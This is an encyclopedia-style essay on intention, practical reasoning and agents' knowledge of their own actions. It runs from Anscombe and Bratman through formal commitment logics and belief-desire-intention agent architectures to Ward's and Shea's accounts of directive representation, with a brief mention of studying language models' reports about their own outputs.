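# Intention in practical reasoning and knowledge of one's own actions without observation

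## What it means to know one's action without observing it

People usually know what they are doing while they do it, and they seldom find out by watching themselves. A woman opening a window can say what she is doing even while looking over her shoulder at a friend. A bystander has to look or ask her to find out. Both may describe the event in the same words, but they know what she is doing in different ways, and philosophers disagree about how fundamental this difference is.

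In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe held that people know their own intentional actions "without observation", and that this knowledge differs in kind from a bystander's. In his Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), Michael Thompson calls her book the founding document of contemporary philosophy of action.

Anscombe used "observation" to mean more than seeing. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, points out that Anscombe came closest to defining it in a remark about limbs. A person normally knows that her knee is bent without relying on a tingle or any other sensation that she could describe separately and treat as a sign. Likewise, knowledge of one's own action without observation does not rest on perceiving the action or inferring it from evidence. Anscombe needed a further argument to show that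 anyone has such knowledge.

### Three uses of "intention"

Anscombe began by separating three ways people speak of intention. A woman may intend to open the window this evening, before she has done anything about it. She may cross the room with the intention of opening it. And once she is pushing up the sash, she is opening it intentionally, which would not be true if she had stumbled against the catch. An account based on one of these uses can easily be wrong about the other two. Anscombe still denied that the word is ambiguous in the way "bank" is. She thought that people who are tempted to speak of different senses of a word that plainly has one do not yet understand the concept.

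The first use raises a puzzle about the future tense, because "I am going to fail this exam" can be a forecast or the announcement of a plan. Anscombe looked for the difference in how the speaker would justify the sentence. In Speaks's example, a student who is forecasting will mention evidence, such as having failed every other exam in the class, while a student who plans to fail will mention something that makes failing attractive, such as annoying her parents.

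Anscombe held that an explanation of the three uses should begin with intentional action. She observed that an intention for the future can remain wholly private, which tempts people to look for intention only inside the mind, and she wanted to start instead from what a person physically does. One of her reasons was that onlookers can usually tell what someone intends from what he is doing. Speaks finds this reason weak because how people find out about something need not reveal what it depends on. For example, physicists learn about electrons from blips on an instrument, but electrons do not depend on the blips.

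Most philosophers of action have since taken the opposite view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009). They hold that an intention is a state that settles an agent on doing something and guides the agent's reasoning and conduct towards doing it, and they explain the other two uses through that state. Donald Davidson at first tried to do without such a state, but changed his mind because of cases in which someone intends to act but has taken no step towards it, like a reviewer who intends to write a book review but hasn't opened the book. Followers of Anscombe reply that the reviewer is already, in a thin sense, on the way to writing it. Much of the case for the orthodox view is based on the role of intentions in planning.

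### One action under many descriptions

Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. If a face at the window makes someone jump and knock a cup off a table, she can say why it happened, but her answer gives a cause, not a reason for acting. The question also doesn't apply when the person can truthfully answer, "I didn't know I was doing that."

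A man sawing a plank may also be sawing oak, making a squeaky noise and sawing one of Smith's planks. These are all descriptions of the same action, and he may know what he is doing under only some of them. He may know that he is sawing a plank, for example, without knowing that it belongs to Smith. Similarly, when Oedipus struck a man he didn't know was his father, he struck the man intentionally but struck his father unintentionally. An action is therefore intentional or unintentional only under a particular description.

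In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a cumulative poison whose effects nobody notices until it is too late for a cure. Party chiefs who control a great state and are exterminating the Jews live in the house with their families. The poisoner has calculated that their deaths would bring good men to power, and he has explained all this to the man at the pump. The man's arm goes up and down as certain muscles contract, and only doctors know their Latin names. The arm's shadow on a rockery looks like a face from one spot, and the pump clicks in a noticeable rhythm.

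All of these are things the man is doing, or that his movements bring about. We can sort them by asking him "Why?" He is moving his arm in order to work the pump, working the pump in order to fill the cistern, and filling the cistern in order to poison the inhabitants. Each answer describes the same action more broadly and states the intention with which he does what the earlier descriptions mention. Thompson notes that this series reverses the order in which he would reason from his end to the means. The muscles and the rhythm are not part of the series. In *Anscombe’s Intention*, an online teaching essay from God and the Good Life, Julia French, Paul Blaschko and Justin Christy ask him "Why?" about each of these, and both times he replies that he did not realise he was doing it.

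Suppose he then hears the clicks and realises that he is beating out a rhythm. On Anscombe's account, he is still not beating it out intentionally, because he knows of it only by having noticed it. Speaks gives a similar example in which a patient sees in a mirror that a machine is moving her arm in circles, so she knows about the movement but is not making it intentionally. Anscombe's test for intentional action therefore already includes a claim about how the agent knows of the action.

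The example also shows a disagreement about side effects. A pumper might know about the poison but say he doesn't care, since he is only doing his job. Anscombe held that, given this answer, he does not poison the household intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the opposite view, that he poisons them intentionally although he neither intends nor wants their deaths. If that is right, people do some things intentionally without intending to do them, and their knowledge of those things seems much more like an ordinary prediction from evidence.

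### The shopper's list and the detective's list

A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but they relate to the basket differently, as becomes clear when a list and the basket don't match. If the shopper's list reads "butter" and the basket holds margarine, the mistake lies in what he did, and he can correct it only by getting some butter. It would be absurd for him to change the word on his list to "margarine" instead. But if the detective's list reads "butter" when the basket holds margarine, the mistake is in the list, and the detective corrects it by changing the word.

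The shopper's list stands in the same relation to his basket whether he wrote it himself, in which case it expresses an intention, or his wife wrote it, in which case it functions as an order. Anscombe limited her point to cases in which the mismatch between list and basket alone constitutes the mistake. A man who buys butter for a guest who cannot eat it has also made a mistake, but the mistake is in his plan, since his basket matches his list.

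Philosophers now call the contrast a difference in direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so if the two don't match, the belief should change. With an intention, what happens should change, because the world is supposed to fit the intention. John Searle did most to popularise the phrase, and he said Anscombe's story was his inspiration. J. L. Austin had used the phrase earlier for a somewhat different purpose.

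Kim Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, argues that Searle and his successors misread the story of the shopper and the detective. Talk of two directions suggests a single relation between mind and world that can run either way. But the detective's mistake is in a record, which resembles a belief, while the shopper's is in a performance, which is an event. Neither the shopper's mental states nor the world at large is at fault. Searle himself wrote that when an intention fails it is, "so to speak, the fault of the world", but he never explained the qualification. Frost would drop direction of fit altogether and compare mistakes in judgment with mistakes in performance. The objection is strong against direction of fit as a theory of what beliefs and intentions are, but it does not affect the modest rule that the lists illustrate, which concerns only what should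 be corrected.

### What the agent knows

A man with "butter" on his shopping list may know what he means to buy but be wrong about what he has bought. Anscombe saw that such cases invite us to divide the agent's knowledge between two objects, what she intends and what actually happens. On this view, a woman at a window knows without observation that she intends to open it, but she needs sight or touch to know that it is opening. If the sash has stuck, she still intends to open the window even though it remains shut. Similarly, someone may intend to walk home by the shortest route but have taken a wrong turning.

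The central question is whether an agent knows only what it intends or also what it is actually doing, and whether it needs observation to know either.

Anscombe rejected the division. She held that what the woman does, opening the window, is the same thing as what happens, and that the woman knows it without observation. Newstead (2009) concludes in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff* that knowledge of one's own action is typically knowledge of a change in the world, not merely of an event in the mind. That makes it riskier than knowledge of an intention. John McDowell, quoted by Ozaltun, holds that an agent has this knowledge only if what she says she is doing is really happening. Newstead similarly holds that a teacher who has planned what to write on the board knows beforehand what she is going to write. On this account, if something stops her, she was wrong to claim that she knew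 it, though not wrong about what she was going to do.

Sceptics doubt that an agent's knowledge of his own action can have the opposite direction of fit from the detective's list. An intention that fails is only unfulfilled, but knowledge has to be true, so they argue that all knowledge must fit the world, as the detective's list does. Newstead defends the claim that agents know their actions without observation but declines to defend the further claim about direction of fit. The pumping case raises a different difficulty, because the man knows that he is poisoning the household partly because somebody told him about the water. "Without observation" therefore cannot mean that his knowledge doesn't depend at all on what he learned from others or through his senses.

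Anscombe explained what is special about the agent's knowledge by reviving a distinction from Thomas Aquinas, who had drawn on Aristotle. Speculative (that is, contemplative) knowledge is derived from the thing known, for example by perception, testimony or inference from evidence. The detective's knowledge of the basket is speculative. Practical knowledge is an agent's knowledge of what it is intentionally doing, and this knowledge helps to make it true that the agent is doing that. Anscombe, quoting Aquinas, called it "the cause of what it understands".

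Several readers of Anscombe think that when she calls an agent's knowledge of an action its cause, she means what Aristotelians call a formal cause, the thing that makes some material into the kind of thing it is. Schwenkler's *Understanding ‘Practical Knowledge’* describes Vashti, who is moving her hand downward, cracking an egg, making a soufflé and preparing her daughter's breakfast. An earlier thought that set her hand moving would cause the movement as an axe-blow causes a tree to fall. On the formal-cause reading, Vashti's understanding of what she is doing makes the movement a step towards the soufflé. Without it, there would be a moving hand and a broken shell, with nothing to unite them as means and end. Schwenkler accepts this but thinks it incomplete, because her knowledge must also guide her movements as she goes, so that she keeps to what she means to do.

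Practical knowledge and knowledge without observation are different notions, though Anscombe ascribed both to the agent. A person knows without observation that her knee is bent, but knowing this does not bend the knee. Schwenkler argues that an agent may rely on perception to know what she is doing, and that her knowledge is still practical as long as it helps bring the action about. On this view, one can agree with Anscombe that agents have practical knowledge of what they are actually doing, but deny that they always have it without observation.

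Researchers have begun to ask related questions of language models. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the network carries out a long series of calculations on the text so far, and the numbers it computes along the way are called its activations. The new token is then added to the text, which the model receives as input for the next step. A model's statement about something it wrote earlier may therefore depend on the written text, much as a bystander's report depends on what he sees, or on activations that existed before the text was written, and experiments are needed to tell which.

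## What intentions do in practical reasoning

Before he started, the man at the pump must have reasoned from the deaths he wanted to something he could do with his hands. That was practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do. An account of it has to explain how such reasoning reaches an action and how a decision already made affects later reasoning.

### The practical syllogism

Aristotle modelled practical reasoning on the syllogism, an argument that draws a conclusion from a general premise and a particular one. In a practical syllogism, the general premise states what is good or needed, and the particular premise states that something within reach is of that kind. One example in the *Nicomachean Ethics* has the premises that one should taste everything sweet and that this thing is sweet. Aristotle held that a person who combines them will taste the thing at once, if he is able to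 and nothing prevents him.

In *On the Movement of Animals*, Aristotle describes someone who reasons that he needs a covering, that a cloak is a covering, and that he therefore needs a cloak. He must make what he needs, so he concludes, "I must make a cloak." Aristotle says this conclusion is an action. That is puzzling, because the words seem to express a judgement about an action, and the man has not yet started making the cloak.

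Anscombe denied that a practical syllogism is a proof that one ought to do something. Someone who accepts the premises of a proof and rejects its conclusion contradicts himself. But a man can agree that dry food suits everyone and that the dish in front of him is dry food, and still not eat it, without contradicting himself. She thought premises that did compel him to act would be absurd, such as a rule to do everything that helps to avoid a car crash. No driver could follow that rule, because many of the things that would help are incompatible with each other. She therefore took the premises to show what is good about something the man can do. His wanting the food shows in his reasoning from these premises towards eating, and is not a further premise.

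Anscombe agreed with Aristotle that the conclusion of practical reasoning is an action. This fits a man who starts eating as soon as he sees the point of it. It fits less well when someone works out on Monday what to do on Saturday, because she seems to have finished reasoning days before she does anything. Anscombe's followers can reply that the action began on Monday, if they count the planner as already on the way to acting. Anyone who finds this reply strained will say that the reasoning ended in an intention.

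Davidson came to think that an intention is an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two difficulties for this view. One is that a smoker may conclude that the balance of reasons favours quitting and still decide to go on smoking. The other, which Michael Bratman raised, concerns ties. Suppose that two trains would suit a traveller equally well. If intending to take one means judging it better than the other, she cannot rationally intend to take either. If it only means judging it no worse, she could intend to take both, even though she knows she can't take both. She needs a way to settle on one train when her judgement favours neither.

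### Intentions as parts of plans

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) based a theory of intention on people's need to plan ahead. He reversed Anscombe's order of explanation by starting with intentions for the future. People have little time to deliberate and cannot foresee much, so it helps them to decide some matters early and let those decisions organise the rest.

Someone who intends to attend a meeting has settled whether to attend, and she will keep the intention unless something gives her reason to reconsider. She still has to work out how to get there before it is too late, a requirement Bratman called means-end coherence. She can ignore any option that would keep her from the meeting. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, add that she can normally assume in her further planning that she will be there.

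A desire has none of these effects. A man may want for years to see Japan without deciding whether to go or looking up flights. He may also want to play basketball and finish a paper today, while knowing that he can't do both. Bratman (1984) points out in *Two Faces of Intention* that it isn't irrational to have both desires, but it would be irrational to intend both. Making a desire stronger doesn't change this. He would still have to weigh even his strongest desire the next time he deliberated, whereas an intention usually spares him from deliberating again.

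Some philosophers still think that intentions consist of desires and beliefs. Sinhababu, in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends this view against Bratman's claim that it cannot explain how intentions persist and enter into further reasoning. But even if Sinhababu is right, only a minority of combinations of desire and belief would play this role. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, similarly argues that an engineer has reason to give intentions a separate place in an artificial agent whether or not they reduce to something else.

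Bratman distinguished two standards of consistency for intentions. A person's intentions are weakly consistent if she could carry them all out together in some possible situation. They are strongly consistent if she could carry them all out together in a world where her beliefs are true. Intentions to be in Boston at noon and to lunch with a friend at noon may be weakly consistent, but they are not strongly consistent if she believes the friend will be in Chicago. Bratman held that rational intentions should normally be strongly consistent, because a plan that cannot work if her beliefs are true does not help her coordinate her actions. This standard rules out beliefs that conflict with her success, but it does not require her to believe that she will succeed.

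### A trip to New York

One of Cariani's examples is a trip to New York to see a Broadway musical. Suppose the traveller lives in Washington and the performance is on Saturday the 14th. She wants to see the musical and believes that she can afford a ticket and that the trains are running. She has also promised to give a lecture in Washington on the Friday evening, and she intends to keep the promise. She compares the trip with a hike and a visit to her brother, and decides to go to New York.

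Her new intention rules out a dinner in Washington on Saturday night. The Friday evening train is also ruled out, because it conflicts with the lecture. But she has not yet decided when to come home, so she can still consider an invitation to supper in Washington on Sunday.

The plan is still partial, and she fills it in by reasoning about means. She buys a theatre ticket, books a hotel room and chooses a Saturday morning train. She can wait until she is hungry to choose a restaurant, but because hotel rooms may run out, she has to book one before further delay would put the trip at risk. Each of these decisions restricts later ones. For example, she can no longer accept a breakfast invitation that would make her miss the train.

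Suppose a singer she loves now announces a concert in Washington on the same Saturday. The concert is incompatible with her plan, so by default she would not consider it. Bratman and his co-authors call this default a compatibility filter and pair it with a "filter override", a set of conditions under which an agent considers an incompatible option anyway. If the concert meets one of those conditions, she compares the two evenings. She may still choose New York. If she chooses the concert, she must also revise the rest of the plan by cancelling the hotel and selling her theatre ticket. She could also reconsider her plan if she learned that the musical had been postponed or if she lost interest in musicals.

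Reconsidering a plan takes time that an agent could spend on something else, so it isn't always worthwhile even when it would lead to a better choice. Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with Rosie, an imaginary repair robot that sets out to fix a terminal's blank display and brings a new picture tube. If Rosie finds that someone has merely turned the contrast down, reconsidering the plan to replace the tube is worthwhile. But if the old tube turns out to be repairable, Rosie may spend so long comparing repair with replacement that the small saving isn't worth it. In another version, Rosie notices a slightly better spare tube nearby and ignores it. Ignoring it is right if comparing the tubes would have delayed important work, but a mistake if the comparison would have been quick.

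"Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning" calls an agent cautious when it reconsiders its plan in response to an incompatible option, and bold when it does not. No rule can avoid both reconsidering needlessly and failing to reconsider when it would be worthwhile, because a rule that always recognised which comparisons were worth making would already have done most of the comparing. Bratman therefore assessed habits of reconsideration by their results over time. On his view, someone who sticks to a plan without thinking about it is rational if she does so from a habit that is reasonable for her to have.

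This defence of stability has a drawback, because a good habit will sometimes keep a person to a plan that she would have done better to drop. Bratman did not want to say that deciding on a trip gives her an extra reason to take it, since a foolish decision could then help to justify itself. But if the benefits of the habit give her a reason to follow this particular plan, the same problem returns. If they don't, it seems that she has good reason to maintain an irrational way of thinking. Bratman later replied that rationality forbids only a combination, such as intending the trip, believing that she must intend to book a train if she is to go, and not intending to book one. She can avoid the combination by deciding to book or by giving up the trip, so her decision to go does not justify itself. This reply explains why she needs to find means, but it gives her no reason to keep her plan,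 because abandoning it satisfies the requirement equally well.

### Commitment in a formal logic

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), turned Bratman's theory into a formal logic for describing artificial agents. They defined intention in terms of beliefs and goals. In their logic, an agent chooses some of the futures that it believes possible, and whatever holds in all the chosen futures is one of its goals. "LATER p" means that p is false now and will be true at some later time. An agent x has a persistent goal that p, relative to a condition q, if:

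1. GOAL(x, LATER p): p becomes true in all the futures that x has chosen.
2. BEL(x, not p): x believes that p is not true yet.
3. x does not give up the goal in clause 1 before x believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false.

For the traveller, p might be that she has seen the musical. She has chosen futures in which she sees it (the first clause) and thinks she has not seen it yet (the second). The third clause expresses her commitment. Without the condition q, she could drop the goal only after seeing the musical or concluding that she never would, even if she found a better concert. The condition q allows her goal to depend on a reason for having it. If she is going because her sister will be in New York, she may drop the goal when she learns that her sister has cancelled.

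Cohen and Levesque then defined intending to do an action a, relative to q, as a persistent goal of a particular kind:

INTEND(x, a, q) = P-GOAL(x, DONE(x, BEL(x, HAPPENS a)?; a), q)

Here P-GOAL stands for a persistent goal, and the question mark indicates a test that x must pass immediately before doing a. The formula means that x is committed to having done a just after believing that it was about to do a. The test excludes accidental success. If a woman intends to switch on a light but then turns it on by leaning against the switch without noticing, she has not done what she was committed to doing. Another definition covers intentions to bring about a result when the agent has not yet worked out all the steps.

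The logic also has to deal with side effects. Bratman's example is a runner who intends to run a marathon and knows that it will wear down her sneakers. She doesn't normally intend to wear them down. If she did, she would be ready to look for ways to do so, as she is for ways to get to the starting line on time. But she wears the sneakers down in every future she has chosen, so Cohen and Levesque's logic counts wearing them down as one of her goals.

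Their solution depends on persistence. Suppose a friend lends her another pair of shoes on the morning of the race. She no longer expects to ruin the sneakers, and she drops that goal at once, although she believes neither that they are worn down nor that they never will be. So she was not committed to wearing them down. She is still committed to running the race, which shows that an agent can have a persistent goal without being committed to its expected side effects.

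If no friend lends her another pair, however, she goes on expecting to ruin the sneakers until she sees that she has, and the goal disappears only then. All three clauses are satisfied, so the definition counts ruining the sneakers as a persistent goal. But whether she had such a goal before the race should not depend on whether a friend lent her shoes. Bratman's test gives the better answer, because in neither case was she looking for ways to wear the sneakers down.

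### The belief-desire-intention loop

Computer scientists also built working systems on this model. A belief-desire-intention architecture, or BDI architecture, stores an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions separately and specifies how each affects the others. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) divide the reasoning of such an agent into deliberation, which selects what to achieve, and means-ends reasoning, which works out how to achieve it. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff gave a widely used version of the procedure in the 1990s. After setting up its initial state, the program repeats these steps:

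1. Read the queue of new events and generate options, given the current beliefs, goals and intentions.
2. Deliberate and select some of the options.
3. Add the selected options to the intentions.
4. Carry out any action that the intentions call for now.
5. Collect new events from outside.
6. Remove the goals and intentions that have succeeded.
7. Remove those that have become impossible.

The last two steps serve much the same purpose as Cohen and Levesque's third clause. Rao and Georgeff also distinguished agents by how readily they give up an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives it up if it believes success is impossible, and an open-minded agent gives it up when it no longer has the underlying goal. In all these systems the programmer decides where intentions are stored, but nobody labels such a store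 in a language model.

The loop doesn't specify how often an agent should reconsider an intention that is still achievable. Researchers studied this in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes while new holes keep appearing. In a simplified version, David Kinny and Georgeff compared agents that reconsidered at fixed intervals. Their cautious agent deliberated again at every clock tick, and their bold agent deliberated only after finishing its current task. As Cariani reports, the bold agent did better when the grid changed slowly, because it wasted no time on deliberation. When the grid changed very fast, the cautious agent did better.

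A timer is a crude way to decide when to reconsider, since it takes no account of what has changed. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette instead had their Tileworld agent reconsider whenever

points for the new hole − points for the current hole > v,

where v is a threshold that the designer sets. With v at 5, for example, an agent heading for a 10-point hole would ignore a new one worth 12 but stop to consider one worth 40. Cariani objects that this rule is too closely tied to one task. An agent that needs only a few more points to reach a target may do best to fill a small hole nearby, which the rule would ignore.

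An agent could instead compare how desirable the two options are overall, but this may take as much computation as the deliberation it was meant to avoid. Cariani proposes that an agent reconsider when an incompatible option is valuable enough in a single respect, one the agent can check with almost no computation. The traveller, for example, can recognise her favourite singer's name without comparing two whole weekends. The proposal is plausible for her, but in an unfamiliar task someone still has to decide which respects are worth checking.

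### Two targets, only one of which can be hit

Planning seems to require intentions that are consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs. Bratman tested how far this requirement extends with an imagined video game case. An ambidextrous player plays two games at once, trying in each to guide a missile into a target. The games are difficult, and he doubts that he will hit either target. He will get a reward for hitting one, but he knows that he cannot hit both, because the games are linked and shut down if he is about to hit both targets at the same moment.

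It can still make sense to try for both. Suppose each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success. If he plays only one game, his chance of the reward is 30%. If he plays both, his chance of being on course for exactly one target is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, and the chance of a shutdown is only 9%.

Bratman argued that if the player hits target 1 through skill, in just the way he was trying to, he hits it intentionally. According to what Bratman called the Simple View, whoever does something intentionally must have intended to do it, so the player must have intended to hit target 1. He was trying to hit target 2 in just the same way, so he must have intended to hit that too. But he knows that he cannot hit both, so having both intentions would make him irrational, yet his strategy is sensible. Bratman concluded that the Simple View is false. The player intends something, such as to try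 for each target, and in carrying out that intention he can hit target 1 intentionally without having intended to hit it.

A defender of the Simple View might say that the player intentionally hit one of the two targets, but did not intentionally hit target 1 in particular. That would be right if he had fired a single shot at two targets standing close together. But in Bratman's game he watches each target separately and corrects each missile by what he sees, so it is hard to deny that he hit target 1 intentionally. The defender might also say that the chance of a reward justifies the player in having inconsistent intentions. Bratman replies that the player can have the same chance without them, because he only needs to try to hit each target.

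Hugh McCann objected that Bratman posits too many mental states. On Bratman's account, the player aims his missile "with the intention" of hitting target 1 and yet doesn't intend to hit it. Bratman has to say that the phrase is ambiguous and here refers to a desire that guides the player's movements. This is awkward for anyone who, like Anscombe, wants to explain the different uses of "intention" together. It would be simpler to say that the player intends to hit both targets and that good reasons can outweigh the requirement of consistency. Others suggest that he has partial intentions, much as a person can be partly confident of something, and some deny that rationality requires consistency as such.

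Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, offers a weaker requirement to those who think that the player may intend to hit both targets. On this requirement, it is irrational to intend two things if you believe that intending one would prevent the other. The player meets this requirement because he doubts his aim, and so doesn't believe that intending to hit target 2 would stop him from hitting target 1. But if target 2 were so easy that he was sure to hit it once he intended to, intending to hit both would defeat his own purpose. Núñez models this proposal on a revision that philosophers had already made to means-end coherence. John Broome imagined a traveller who must wake at six to catch a flight and whose neighbour's donkey wakes him at six every day. The traveller doesn't need to intend to wake at six, because he will wake then anyway.

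The weaker requirement would be too weak for planning, and Núñez does not argue that it should replace the usual one. Imagine a woman who applies for jobs in Boston and Chicago, doubts that she will get either, and knows that she could accept only one. The weaker requirement allows her to intend to take both jobs. But she cannot sensibly rent a flat in Boston, or turn down an invitation there on the ground that she will be living in Chicago, because she has not settled on either job. The player is in the same position with his targets, so if an intention is a state that settles what an agent will do, Bratman is right that the player does not intend to hit target 1. McCann can still use "intention" for whatever guides the player's hand, but an intention in that sense need not rule out incompatible options, and ruling them out is much of what intentions do in a plan.

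## When an inner state represents an action to be done

The state that guides the video game player's hand, whatever we call it, may represent hitting the target or merely make his hand move. Many bodily states produce useful results without representing them. A heartbeat sends oxygen round the body, but nothing in the heart represents the delivery of oxygen. Anyone who holds that an intention or a pattern of brain activity represents an action should therefore explain what this adds to the claim that it causes the action.

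### Representations and triggers

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey asked what makes a physical state function as a representation at all. He called this the job description challenge, and thought it more pressing than explaining why a representation has one content and not another. A good answer should fit things that people ordinarily call representations, such as maps and memories, without counting almost everything as a representation. Ramsey complained that scientists often say a neuron represents something merely because it reliably responds to that thing. The immune system reliably responds to infections, but nobody thinks its job is to represent them.

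Nearly all of Ramsey's examples represent how things are. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, asks Ramsey's question about directive states, which shape what a system does. Some of these are directive representations, whose content is something to bring about, so they are satisfied or unsatisfied rather than true or false. Everyday examples include blueprints and the painted footprints that show travellers where to stand in an airport body scanner. Ward also counts desires and intentions as directive representations.

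Other directive states are only triggers, Ward's term for states that reliably bring about a specific behaviour but do not represent it. She borrows an example from Carolyn Price, who noted that it would be unnatural to say the heart tells the blood to distribute oxygen. Another example is a spinal motoneuron, a nerve cell that connects the spinal cord to a muscle. When the cell fires, the muscle is more likely to contract, but Ward denies that the firing represents a command to contract, because the word "command" explains nothing further once we know how the cell acts on the muscle.

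Existing answers to Ramsey do not separate intentions from triggers, because philosophers designed those answers for perception. One popular answer is that a state represents a bagel only if it can occur when there is no bagel, as when someone imagines one. Directive states pass this test too easily. A cook intends to make a soufflé before there is a soufflé, but the heart also contracts before the oxygen arrives, so both pass.

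### One outcome, different behaviours

Ward looks for a better test by asking what we gain from calling a state a representation. In perception, doing so often helps us explain how one thing stays constant while another varies. For example, a friend walking away can look the same size to us although her image on the retina shrinks. In action, an agent often reaches the same outcome in circumstances that call for different behaviour. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner may go to the shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, depending on the time and how much cash she has. Her intention explains why she would end up with the ingredient in any of these circumstances.

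Ward finds the same pattern in the premotor cortex, a part of the brain that helps prepare movements. A state there can lead a monkey to grasp objects of different shapes and textures, using different fingers and starting from different hand positions. Later processes adjust the movement if the object is slippery or awkward to hold. We can explain why the monkey succeeds in so many conditions by saying that the state represents grasping.

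On Ward's account, a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and can do so through different behaviours. "Specific" means, roughly, that fine-grained changes to the state would produce fine-grained changes in the outcome. The specificity condition excludes the states of the cerebellum that keep a person balanced while she throws a ball. She needs them to throw, but also for many other actions, and they do not represent throwing in particular.

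The state only has to be capable of producing the action through different behaviours. Suppose a state in someone's brain has always made her grasp things in the same way, but would make her use other fingers if she lost one. Ward still counts it as a representation of grasping. An investigator applying the test to a brain or an artificial network therefore has to find out what the state would cause in circumstances that may never arise, and observing its usual effects may not be enough.

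The motoneuron fails the test because it can make the muscle contract in only one way, by releasing a chemical where it meets the muscle. Ward draws the same conclusion about the Watt governor, a device that regulates the speed of a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning arms rises and partly closes a valve through a mechanical linkage. Because the angle of the arms controls the valve only through this linkage, it does not represent how far the valve should open.

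A thermostat is a harder case. In a cold room, a switch closes and the heating comes on. The closed switch can produce heat in only one way, by completing a circuit, so it is a trigger. But setting the dial to 20 degrees makes the heating come on when the room is cold and go off when it is warm, and a slight turn of the dial slightly changes the resulting temperature. If turning the heating on and turning it off are different behaviours, the setting meets both of Ward's conditions. Someone might accept that the setting is a representation, since people use the dial to give an instruction. But anyone who thinks a thermostat is too simple to contain representations will need a stricter test than Ward's.

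Ward prefers her test to one she finds in Price's work. On one reading, Price holds that we need to mention a represented goal only when the same movement serves different functions on different occasions, such as raising an arm, which may greet a friend or shield the eyes. Ward objects that a bacterium's flagellum can also move it towards food on one occasion and away from danger on another, however simple the bacterium is inside. Whether a system represents goals should depend partly on its internal workings. Price's test also seems too strict for an animal whose navigation system always guides it back to its birthplace. If one state makes the animal swim in water and fly in the air, saying that the state represents getting home helps explain how the animal gets there, even though its movements always serve the same function.

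### Objections to Ward's account

This account depends on what counts as a different behaviour. A motoneuron meets its muscle at many points, and it could cause a contraction by releasing neurotransmitter at some of them rather than others. A heart can circulate blood by beating 80 or 90 times a minute. If these count as different behaviours, the motoneuron and the heart are representations after all.

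Ward sketches two replies. The first is that the purposes of an explanation determine which differences matter, and researchers seldom care at which points the chemical is released. But then whether a state is a representation depends on what somebody is trying to explain. The second is that two behaviours differ only if the system that uses the representation treats them differently. Ward admits that the second reply may be circular or may raise the same problem in another form. She also points out that theories of perception face a similar difficulty, since an object seen from a millimetre further away could count as a new stimulus, but this does not solve the problem for either kind of theory.

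Her own examples suggest another restriction, which is to count only variation that compensates for changed circumstances. The monkey changes its grip because an object is slippery or a finger is hurt, and so still manages to grasp the object. A motoneuron doesn't release its chemical at different points in order to overcome an obstacle, so under this restriction it would remain a trigger however finely we divided its behaviour. The heart is a harder case because it beats faster during exercise. But other systems in the body raise its rate, so a state in one of those systems would be a better candidate for a representation than the contraction itself.

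Some philosophers hold almost the opposite of Ward's view, that a representation is more directive the more closely it is connected to behaviour. They often use signalling games, in which a sender observes the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who then acts. They treat the signal as an order if the receiver always responds to it in the same way, and as a report if the receiver deliberates and acts differently on different occasions. Ward replies that these philosophers already assume that the signal is a representation and ask only what kind of content it has. A close connection to behaviour could not be enough to make something a representation, because the heart's contractions are closely connected to the movement of the blood but do not represent it.

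Butlin (2021), in *Directive Content*, also asks about kinds of content. As Ward quotes him, a representation with directive content tells the system that uses it what to do. Such an instruction can be hard to distinguish from a description of how valuable an action would be, because either could come before the same movement. When a woman reaches for a mug, a state in her brain might instruct her motor system to reach, in which case the state is satisfied if she reaches. Or it might represent reaching as worth a certain amount, in which case it is true or false, and other processes must still compare reaching with the alternatives. Butlin's definition classifies states that we already regard as representations, whereas Ward's test determines which states those are.

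Many states that neuroscientists call motor representations would not count as representations on Ward's account, because they can produce only one behaviour. She regards this as an advantage, since scientists use the word "represent" loosely. Surveys have found that researchers are often unsure when to use it, but those surveys mostly concerned sensory states, and Ward only suspects that there is more uncertainty about other states. Physiologists would lose little by dropping the word where they have a complete causal explanation, as with the motoneuron, because they can give that explanation without it.

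Shea (2018) proposes a weaker condition in *Descriptive and Directive Representation*. He holds that a state has the directive content "produce C" if its producing C is part of the direct explanation of how the system performs its functions. The state need not be able to produce C through different behaviours, and the system need not check whether C has come about. A motor command to hold out the right arm can therefore have directive content for Shea even if it always works in the same way, whereas Ward would count it as a trigger. They would agree that the woman's intention to drink from the mug, which she could carry out with either hand or through a straw, has directive content.

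### States that both describe and direct

In Shea's example, holding out an arm shifts a person's weight, and other parts of the motor system respond to the command by tensing muscles in the legs and pelvis before any sensory feedback from the arm arrives. They can do this because the command is a reliable sign that the arm will soon be up. Shea concludes that the command has descriptive as well as directive content.

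Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, had already named such states after the pushmi-pullyu, a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. She begins with Anscombe's point that a list may direct a shopper or record what he has bought, and suggests that some representations do both at once.

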